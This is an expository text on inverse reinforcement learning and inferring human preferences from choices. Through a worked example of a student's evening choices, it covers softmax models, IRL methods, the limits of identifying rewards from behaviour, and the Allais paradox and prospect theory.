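Here Q(a) is the value of the action, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number σ measures how noisy the choices are, and 1/σ is their *sharpness*. When the sharpness is very high, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is close to zero, she chooses almost at random. With a sharpness of 1, Ana's probabilities are:

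| Option | Value if γ = 0.9 | Probability | Value if γ = 0.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 4 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.24 |
| See the friend | 5 | 0.21 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Study | 6.2 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.09 |

Economists derive the formula by assuming that choices depend partly on circumstances the observer can't see. Suppose each option's total value to Ana is Q plus a random shock that only she knows about. For example, her friend may have sounded unhappy on the phone, or she may have a headache that makes studying worse. She picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). All the totals then fall below x with probability exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(Q) over the options. Integrating over the possible values x of the highest total shows that she picks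 option a with probability exp(Q(a))/S, which is softmax with σ equal to 1.

Daniel McFadden had already used this derivation for one-off choices, and Rust extended it to choices with future consequences. Modellers assume a Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive, but note that normally distributed shocks would give no such formula and would require far more computation.

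Computer scientists derive softmax using *entropy*, −Σ P(a) log P(a), which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. Suppose the observer knows only that Ana studies on seven evenings out of ten. She might always rest on the other three, or always see her friend. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. That policy gives resting and seeing her friend a probability of 0.15 each.

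Usually the observer records several features of the behaviour, such as hours of company and exams passed, and requires the policy to match their average totals. For a single choice, the matching policy with the highest entropy is the one where log P(a) equals a weighted sum of the option's features plus a constant shared by all options. Taking exponentials gives softmax. The weights, called Lagrange multipliers, are the inferred rewards for each feature.

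The two derivations explain differently why the patient Ana doesn't study on three evenings in ten. In the economist's version, she always takes her best option, and on those evenings something unseen makes another option better. In the entropy version, she acts as if she valued variety in her own behaviour for its own sake. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would. A third view, common in Bayesian methods, is that she sometimes makes mistakes. All three give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from a record of her evenings which is right.

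Softmax also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on the difference in their values, not on which other options are available. The experiments with two similar job candidates contradict this.

### From choices to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed policy was optimal and looked for the reward function that most clearly separated it from the alternatives. This *maximum-margin* method needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the margin could grow indefinitely. If Ana's observer allows no reward above 10, the method sets R to 10, which makes studying worth 8 and gives it a margin of 3 over seeing the friend. A computer can solve even large problems of this kind quickly. But in this example the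 limit determines the answer, rather than anything about Ana, so an observer who allowed rewards of up to 20 would conclude that passing was worth 20 to her.

The maximum-margin method also works poorly when people are inconsistent. Suppose Ana studies on seven of ten similar evenings, sees her friend on two and rests on one. Seeing the friend is always worth more than resting, so no value of R makes resting the best option.

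The *maximum-entropy* method can use all ten evenings. The observer guesses a value for R, calculates how often Ana would study according to softmax, and compares this with what she did. With a sharpness of 1, she would study on 2.9 evenings out of ten if R were 6, which is too few, and on 9.4 if R were 10, which is too many. The predicted and observed numbers match when R is 7.96, close to the 8 in the original table. This value also makes the ten observed choices most probable, so Rust's approach would give the same answer. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches are equivalent whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features. The estimate depends on the assumed sharpness. With a sharpness of 2, the same ten evenings would give an R of 7.21.

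If the aim is only to imitate someone, it may not be necessary to recover their reward function. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to build a learner that performs almost as well as an expert under the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

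*Bayesian* methods keep several reward functions in play and calculate how probable each one is. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same procedure can infer a discount factor. Suppose the observer knows all of Ana's rewards and thinks it equally likely that her γ is 0.9 or 0.5. She sees her friend, which has a probability of 0.21 if she is patient and 0.67 if she is impatient. The probability that she is impatient rises from 0.5 to

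0.67 / (0.67 + 0.21) = 0.76

If she sees her friend on three such evenings in a row, it rises to 0.97. If she studies on the fourth, it falls to 0.79. The observer can also use these probabilities to predict what she will do next. Before the first evening, the chance that she would see her friend was 0.44, the average of 0.21 and 0.67. If she sees her friend that evening, the chance that she will do so next time is 0.56.

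These figures depend on the observer's assumptions. With a sharpness of 3, a single evening out would put the probability of impatience at 0.97, because a patient Ana would hardly ever make such a large mistake. The figures also depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. If the observer adds a patient Ana who gives herself only a 0.8 chance of passing, and starts with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses, three evenings out put the probability of impatience at only 0.73, and most of the rest goes to the patient Ana who doubts she will pass.

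When the rewards are obvious, researchers can use choices to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They then used the directions of the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so Bayesian programs sample them. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the maximum-margin method is a special case of their own, in which the observer expects most rewards to be close to zero and picks the most probable reward function.

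Most of these methods require the modeller to know how each action changes the situation, and to solve a new planning problem for each reward function they try. *Adversarial* methods avoid this by learning from examples. One neural network controls a simulated agent, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the person's. The first network learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the person's. In the earliest version, the discriminator's scores are specific to the setting in which it was trained. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore splits the score into a reward and a measure of how promising each situation is.

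Fu and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated four-legged creature. When they disabled two of its legs, the policy from the earlier method failed completely, but an agent trained on the AIRL reward learned a new way to crawl. AIRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only if each action has a fully predictable outcome and rewards depend on situations alone. The guarantee wouldn't cover Ana, because she finds the act of studying unpleasant, so her reward depends partly on what she does.

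### Roads, crossings and a game

Route finding is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) treated each stretch of road as a state and each turn as an action, and inferred rewards from 110 million trips by Google Maps users. They learned rewards rather than a policy because a policy would need different instructions for every destination, whereas the reward for using a road can stay the same wherever the driver is going. Ordinary route-finding software can then use these rewards to pick the best route.

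The final model had 360 million adjustable numbers. It was compared with a system that picked the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In relative terms, the new model was 15.9% more accurate for driving and 24.1% more accurate for mopeds and scooters. For driving worldwide, the older system chose exactly the route the person took on about 43% of trips, and the new model did so on about 50%. This is a demanding test because one different turn counts as a miss.

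Most of the improvement came from giving each stretch of road its own reward. In nine test cities, the hand-set system matched 42.7% of car trips. A simple model based on general features such as distance and speed limit matched 45.5%, and a model with a separate reward for every stretch matched 49.3%. Such a reward may predict well without showing why drivers prefer a road. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learnt a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which corrected the map's mistake but didn't reflect drivers' tastes. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learnt rewards won't reflect what users prefer. All the trips came from people using navigation at the time, so some routes were presumably the app's own suggestions.

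Barnes and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the model covered every possible route before assuming that the driver would follow the best one. Its route predictions were slightly more accurate with a limit of ten steps than with no limit. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, by considering many nearby routes and approximating the rest.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow the horizon to change from moment to moment. They used recordings of two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people had to cross a street within 30 seconds without being hit by a car. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every other car. The model contains several planners that share one reward function. Each adds up the rewards over a different number of steps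 and uses a learnt estimate of the rewards after that. Another part of the model sets each planner's weight according to the current situation.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on episodes they hadn't used for training. The table gives the proportion of moments at which each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Street crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
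| Standard AIRL, unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths, changing with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting foresight made the reward-based models more accurate, and letting it vary helped further. But a network trained by direct imitation, to predict which action people take in each situation, was more accurate than any of them. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also beat the reward-based models and matched the network's score of 0.794. Direct imitation has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to make exactly this kind of prediction. When the models played whole episodes on their own, the model with varying foresight matched each participant's success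 rate slightly more closely than direct imitation did.

It is less clear that the model measures foresight. In the crossing task, inferred planning depth varied less across situations in more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.295. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for people's scores, the correlation was −0.225 and no longer statistically significant. They suggest testing the model more directly by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred depth changes.

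Rucker and colleagues used inferred rewards to change what people do. Participants played a 15-second computer game in which they earned points by touching targets that appeared at random and vanished after a second. The researchers inferred reward functions from two earlier players, one strong and one weak, and used them to set the points for each target, so new players earned more by moving as one of the earlier players had. Some groups of new players touched more targets than a control group whose targets were all worth one point. Rucker and colleagues doubt that such functions reveal what a person finds rewarding, and prefer to treat them as information about behaviour.

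### How people read one another's goals

People routinely solve the inverse problem of inferring goals from actions. If Ana picks up her textbook and heads for the library, her flatmate can guess her goal. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict actions from beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from actions. According to one theory, the flatmate uses a forward model to predict what Ana would do given each possible goal, and then judges which goal best fits what she did.

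Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this theory in 2009. They showed people simple animated figures moving around obstacles and asked which of several places each figure was heading for. They then compared the answers with the inferences of a Bayesian model in which the figures planned their routes fairly efficiently. Rucker and colleagues report that the model's inferences correlated highly with people's own, and that later experiments supported the result. This is good evidence about how observers think, but not evidence that the people they observe maximise reward, since observers might see an efficient plan where there is only a habit.

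Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people interpret one another by weighing rewards against costs, and Jara-Ettinger has described this ability as inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose resting is worth 4 to Ana, but she instead walks across town in heavy rain for a meal with her friend. If the walk costs her 2, an observer can infer that the meal and his company are worth at least 6 to her. If he lived next door and the walk cost her nothing, the observer could infer only that they are worth at least 4.

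Observers can also take mistaken beliefs into account. Suppose the friend has moved to a different café this week, and Ana goes to the old one. An observer who assumed she knew about the move might conclude that she likes the old café for its own sake. Someone who knew she hadn't heard would conclude that she wants to see her friend and is wrong about where he is. In 2017 Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published a model that infers desires and beliefs together, and allows the beliefs to be false. Many methods in econometrics and machine learning instead assume that people are right about the consequences of their actions.

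## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

If an observer doesn't know Ana's rewards and allows that her beliefs may be false, very different explanations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose she usually spends her evenings with her friend, sometimes rests and hardly ever studies. She may be impatient, care little about the exam, or doubt that studying would help.

| Reading of Ana | γ | Reward for passing | Chance she gives studying of working | Value of studying | Value if the result came the same evening | Value if she learnt that studying always works |
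|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Uninterested | 0.9 | 4.44 | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Doubtful | 0.9 | 8 | 0.56 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

On all three readings, seeing the friend is worth 5, resting 4 and studying 3 (4.44 and 0.56 are rounded). Softmax therefore gives the same probabilities each time, so an observer couldn't tell which reading is right even after watching a thousand such evenings. But the best advice for Ana depends on the reading. If she is impatient, she might benefit from a treat straight after studying. If she is uninterested, she is already spending her evenings as she wants, though she might ask herself why she entered for the exam. If she is doubtful, she needs to find out her real chances.

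An observer could separate the readings by changing the situation. As the last two columns show, bringing the result forward gets only the impatient Ana to study, and reassurance again works only on the doubtful Ana. But these tests assume that Ana maximises a discounted sum of rewards, given her beliefs, both before and after the change. A reward function is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions together single it out, and here that depends heavily on the assumptions.

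### Different rewards, same choices

Even if Ana were perfectly rational and the observer knew her beliefs and her discount factor, her choices wouldn't fully determine her rewards. Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number would change none of her choices, so the observer can't tell from them how much she cares about anything in absolute terms, or whether she cares more than her flatmate does.

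*Reward shaping* can change the rewards much more drastically. Programmers use it to speed up training, by giving a learner extra reward for progress. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Whenever Ana goes from state s to state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to her reward. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

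because everything after Φ(s₀) cancels. Ana can't change the state she starts from, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and she ranks the policies as before.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and let Φ be 8 when Ana is prepared for the exam and 0 otherwise. The reward for studying rises from −1 to −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the reward for passing falls from 8 to 0. The original Ana dislikes studying but wants to pass, while the second Ana loves studying and doesn't care about passing, yet they make the same choices. An observer couldn't tell them apart by cancelling the exam, even though someone who loves studying might be expected to carry on. The formula also takes away 8 if the second Ana stops being prepared without having passed, so studying is now worth 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1 to her, the same as to the original Ana. To rule out the second Ana, the observer has to assume that people's rewards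 include no such penalty for preparing without passing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that scaling and shaping always preserve the best policies, and that no other change is certain to do so without more knowledge of the environment. An observer who does know the environment can also shift rewards between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. Suppose Ana has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies. Rewards of 8 for passing and 0 for failing average 6.4, but so do rewards of 6 for passing and 8 for failing. Someone who would rather fail could therefore study just as often as someone who wants to pass.

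Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this kind of ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. At the present odds, both sets of exam rewards make studying worth 4.76, so they give the same forecasts. But if a tutor could make passing certain, the average exam reward would rise from 6.4 to 8 if Ana wants to pass and fall to 6 if she doesn't. Shaping is also harmless until the discount factor changes. If γ drops to 0.5, the original rewards make studying worth 3, while the shaped ones still make it worth 6.2.

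### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

So far the observer has known how Ana turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. Their argument runs as follows:

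1. Behaviour reveals at most a person's policy.
2. The policy results from a planner and a reward function together, so anyone who wants to know the reward function has to separate the two.
3. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.
4. Preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not pick out the reasonable one.
5. The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward function that behaviour alone can't establish.

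The third step is easy to prove. One possible planner produces Ana's actual policy whatever her rewards are. If she uses that planner, her behaviour is consistent with her wanting anything.

A planner that aims for the lowest total reward instead of the highest causes more trouble. If we reverse the sign of all the patient Ana's rewards, resting brings −4, her friend −5, studying 1 and passing −8. Studying now has the lowest value of the three options, −6.2. An Ana who always picks her worst option will therefore study, as the rational Ana does with the original rewards. A helper who accepted this reading would try to make her fail the exam. Watching her in new situations wouldn't expose the mistake, because both readings predict the same choices in every situation.

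A helper also cannot find a policy that is safe under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for every policy there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

People often deal with this problem by preferring simpler hypotheses, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy it produces. But some absurd combinations are hardly more complex than the policy. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards with rewards that are all zero. Another pairs the familiar reward of 1 for whatever Ana does with a planner that chooses the largest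 immediate reward. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards also takes only a short instruction, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable combination is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

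### Does the argument succeed?

The conjecture is the weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Describing Ana's goals and biases may take a very long program, but describing everything she would do also takes one. If the shortest way to generate her behaviour is to run her real goals through her real planning, the reasonable combination is about as simple as any, and the absurd ones would have to contain it to produce the same behaviour. They can reply that the reasonable combination must also specify which of her choices are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to work this out from the choices. That is weak evidence for the conjecture.

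The reading that reverses the signs is harder to rule out. The ordinary reading of Ana might be slightly simpler, since it doesn't need an extra instruction to reverse them. If every extra binary digit in a program halves the probability of a hypothesis, ten digits would make the reversed reading about a thousand times less likely. But this advantage depends on the programming language, because the ordinary reading would need the extra instruction in a language whose basic operation is to minimise.

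An argument like this is less of a problem for the use of simplicity in physics, even though one could treat the entire history of the universe as its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, observes that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either. But two readings of Ana can make the same predictions and still call for opposite kinds of help. Physicists can also run experiments to learn what happens from other starting points, whereas the observer in this argument already knows what Ana would do in every situation.

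So behaviour without assumptions can't settle what anyone wants, but a modest assumption is enough to exclude the most absurd readings. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, Ana is not aiming for her worst option. The assumption doesn't help to choose between the milder readings, which are the ones people argue about in practice. With γ at 0.9, studying has a value of 3.32 on the night both for a present-biased Ana with a factor of 0.6 who values passing at 8 and for an unbiased Ana who values passing at 4.8.

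Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative, though that doesn't settle whether they have to be value judgements. But Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

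### When the assumed planner is wrong

If every inference about what a person wants has to assume how she plans, it matters how much error a slightly wrong assumption can cause. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. They prove that if the observer's discount factor γ differs at all from the person's, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a distance they consider very large. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the probabilities the person uses to plan.

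When large rewards nearly cancel, a small error in the assumed γ can reverse a conclusion about what someone prefers. Suppose studying is an ordeal worth −884 to Ana, passing is worth 1,000, and her γ is 0.89. Studying then has a value of 6, so she prefers it to seeing her friend. An observer who knows about the ordeal but assumes a γ of 0.9 infers that passing is worth about 988.9. Anyone who later combined that figure with the correct γ would calculate a value of −3.9 for studying and wrongly conclude that it was her worst option.

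With Ana's usual numbers, an error of the same size barely matters. If her γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89, the inferred reward for passing is 8.09 instead of 8. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the worst case over all possible reward functions, and they accept that ruling some out might avoid it, as long as the true one remains. But they point out that estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, so real errors about γ may be much larger than 0.01. Confusing 0.5 with 0.9 changed the inferred reward for passing the exam from 8 to 4.44.

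Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse on this measure. If Ana is almost indifferent between resting and seeing her friend, a slight miscount of her evenings can reverse their inferred ranking. This may matter little if she really is almost indifferent, but behaviour alone can't show whether a small difference in frequency reflects a weak preference or a strong one that she acts on erratically.

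A mistake about the sharpness of softmax choice does much less harm, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and leaves their ranking of policies unchanged. In the example with ten evenings, the assumed sharpness affected the estimate for the exam only because the observer had already fixed the other rewards.

A bias can help an observer who knows about it work out what a person wants. Suppose passing the exam is worth either 8 or 14 to Ana, and γ is 0.9. If she is perfectly rational, she studies in both cases, so her choice doesn't show which value is right. If she has a present-bias factor of 0.6, studying is worth 3.32 to her on the night if passing is worth 8, and 6.56 if passing is worth 14. She then studies only if passing is worth 14, so an observer who knows about the bias can tell the two cases apart. An observer who thinks she is unbiased and sees her go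 out will wrongly conclude that passing is worth less than 6.67 to her.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar pattern with simulated people. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function without first making assumptions about that person's biases. The simulated people moved around small random environments, and each had one of 64 possible reward functions. Some planned rationally, while others were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. When the observer knew how a person planned, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which behaviour revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did. Chan and colleagues also give the example of a driver merging into a lane. A driver who plans far ahead behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed,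 but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

When the observer instead treated a systematic bias as random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. An observer that knew the kind of bias but only roughly how strong it was still did better than one that assumed noise. These results don't mean that biased people are generally easier to understand, because Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with each bias at its most informative strength, and the true reward function was always among the observer's 64 candidates.

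### What each remedy assumes

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make an assumed planner more realistic: adding detail by hand and learning it from data. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took the first approach in 2016, with a method that infers a person's preferences together with any present bias or false beliefs. Suppose Ana takes a longer route to the library that avoids the café where her friend is sitting. A standard softmax model treats the detour as a mistake, but a model that allows for people foreseeing temptation can treat it as evidence that she wants to study.

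This remedy assumes that the person's real bias is one of those in the model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the danger with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after some late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. But an analyst whose model includes only present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

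Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead, by training a neural network to reproduce the choices of simulated agents with various biases. They had to assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption does not solve the problem of reversed signs, so they also either assumed that the agent is close to optimal or used a set of tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so imprecisely that the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A better network might plan more precisely, but it would need the same assumptions.

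To separate goals from beliefs, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, ask people to compare short stretches of behaviour. They give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid, and who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. She prefers to see it go left. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch as

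r₀ + r₁ + … + V̂(final state)

where V̂ is her own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. Two stretches that end in the same state have the same V̂, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Her false belief then shows up in V̂ and doesn't distort the rewards. The method assumes that she has a reward function in the first place, and that she judges every stretch by imagining the future unfolding in the same way.

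It is also difficult to infer the preferences of people who are still finding out what they like, because most methods assume that they already know. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out which option is best for this learner but may learn nothing about the others. For example, someone who watches a thriller every night from the start may love only thrillers or may like all films equally.

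The second kind of learner makes softmax choices based on estimates that approach the truth, so her less frequent choices reveal more. If Ana ends up studying on 71% of evenings and seeing her friend on 21%, and the observer knows that the sharpness is 1, the difference in value is log(0.71/0.21), or about 1.2, which matches the difference between 6.2 and 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that observers can recover such differences more and more accurately over time, but only if the learner's mistakes follow softmax.

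Even watching someone learn may not let us distinguish her rewards from her expectations. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner who receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one who receives none but starts with matching value estimates. Suppose one version of Ana gets extra satisfaction from feeling prepared, while another gets none but starts out optimistic about the benefits of preparation. Under a broad range of rules for choosing actions, they would behave identically throughout learning.

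A more cautious approach is to narrow down the possible rewards without choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine behaviour from several imperfect people and set a limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best. The same idea applies to one person on different days. Suppose Ana goes out one evening when she is tired, and the observer assumes that this is at most 2 worse than her best option. With γ at 0.9, studying can then be worth at most 7, so passing is worth at most 8.89. When rested, she studies, and the observer assumes that this is at most 1 worse than her best option. Studying must then be worth at least 4, so passing is worth at least 5.56. The range from 5.56 to 8.89 is informative only if both limits are correct. If passing is really worth 10, going out was 3 worse than studying,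 and the observer has excluded the true value. With several people, the method also assumes that they share one reward function, which is more plausible for operators of the same robot than for students choosing how to spend an evening.

Varying the environment, as in the tests that separated the three readings of Ana, can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on people who always choose optimally. An observer who sees such people in environments with every possible pattern of consequences can work out their rewards, except for the scale and an added constant. The observer must assume that the rewards stay the same across environments and that the planner is known. The second assumption is needed because an Ana with reversed goals who always aims for the worst outcome by those goals would respond to every change of environment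 just as the rational Ana does.

The observer could also ask Ana, "Do you think studying would help?" Her answer could identify the doubtful Ana in a minute, without rearranging the exam. This assumes that she answers honestly and knows the answer. She probably knows what she thinks of her chances, but she may be less reliable about her own values and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the questions come in a different order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answers are also behaviour, so someone defending the reversed reading could say that she misreports her goals as consistently as she defeats them. An observer can dismiss that reading only by assuming that Ana usually means what she says.

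## How well do reward-maximising models predict human choices?

A model can forecast what Ana will do even if her behaviour fits many reward functions, as long as those functions imply the same choices in the situations she will face. On tasks with many steps, such as crossing a street, models that imitate people directly have predicted their actions better than models with a reward function. Choices between gambles show more precisely where maximising models go wrong, because the experimenter can state every payoff and probability, and expected utility theory then makes definite predictions.

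### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of euros.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. Option A pays 1 million on every ticket. Option B pays 5 million on ten of the first eleven tickets, nothing on the other one, and 1 million on tickets 12 to 100. Options C and D match A and B respectively on the first eleven tickets, but pay nothing on the rest. Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people choose D over C because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D has the larger prize. Let the utility of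 winning nothing be 0, the utility of 5 million be 1, and the utility of 1 million be u. Choosing A means that u is greater than 0.10 + 0.89u, so u is above 0.909. Choosing D means that 0.10 is greater than 0.11u, so u is below 0.909. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. Under expected utility theory, tickets 12 to 100 can't affect either choice, because A and B pay the same on them, as do C and D. Only the first eleven tickets matter, and on those the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

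Adding random error doesn't solve the problem. The difference in expected utility is 0.11u − 0.10 in both choices, so softmax with a fixed sharpness predicts that equal proportions will choose A and C. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes, and 82% of participants chose the equivalent of A, but only 17% chose the equivalent of C.

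### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different formula for how good a gamble seems:

V = π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + …

Each x is a gain or loss compared with a reference point, usually what the person has now, and v is how good or bad that change seems. The curve v gets flatter as amounts grow. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called *loss aversion*. The function π turns each probability p into a decision weight, which is higher than p for small probabilities and lower than p for large ones, except that certainty has a weight of 1.

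Suppose the weights for 0.10, 0.11 and 0.89 are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.70, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. Suppose also that winning 1 million seems 0.8 times as good as winning 5 million. Then A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.19 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.75, while C is worth 0.16 and D is worth 0.19. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose A over B and D over C, as observed. The same estimates would give Ana's 0.8 chance of passing her exam a weight of about 0.61. If nothing else changes, studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.61 × 8 = 3.4 instead of 4.76, and she would rather rest.

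Prospect theory replaces expected utility but is still a maximising model. It assigns each gamble a number that doesn't depend on the other options, and predicts that people choose the gamble with the highest number. Because it has more adjustable parameters than expected utility, it is bound to fit old data at least as well, so the two should be compared on how well they predict new choices.

### Nearly ten thousand gambles

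Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran this test on 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. They trained neural networks to find the best curves for utility or decision weights, rather than assuming particular ones, and kept the rest of each theory fixed. They trained each model on about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

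| Model | What it can adjust | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one set of decision weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of classic theories | Two utility functions and two sets of weights, blended differently for each pair | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything, including how one gamble affects the worth of the other | 84.81% |

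Expected utility predicts choices well considering how clearly it fails on the Allais problems, and prospect theory improves on it by less than one percentage point. Researchers designed the classic problems to expose violations of expected utility, but those violations don't affect the choice in most pairs from a broad sample. The networks' learnt decision weights also exaggerated small probabilities much less than usual, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems.

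Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, predicted choices better than the original when the networks had only as much data as earlier experiments provided, but slightly worse when they had the full dataset. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the worth of each gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with.

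### When the alternative changes the value

This last result, known as *context dependence*, conflicts with the idea that people carry a fixed utility function from one choice to the next. In slides for a 2025 conference, Schwartzstein (2025) writes the standard economic assumption as U(x|S) = U(x), meaning that the utility of an option x is the same whatever set S it belongs to. The alternative he considers is

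U(x|S) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x, S) uⱼ(x)

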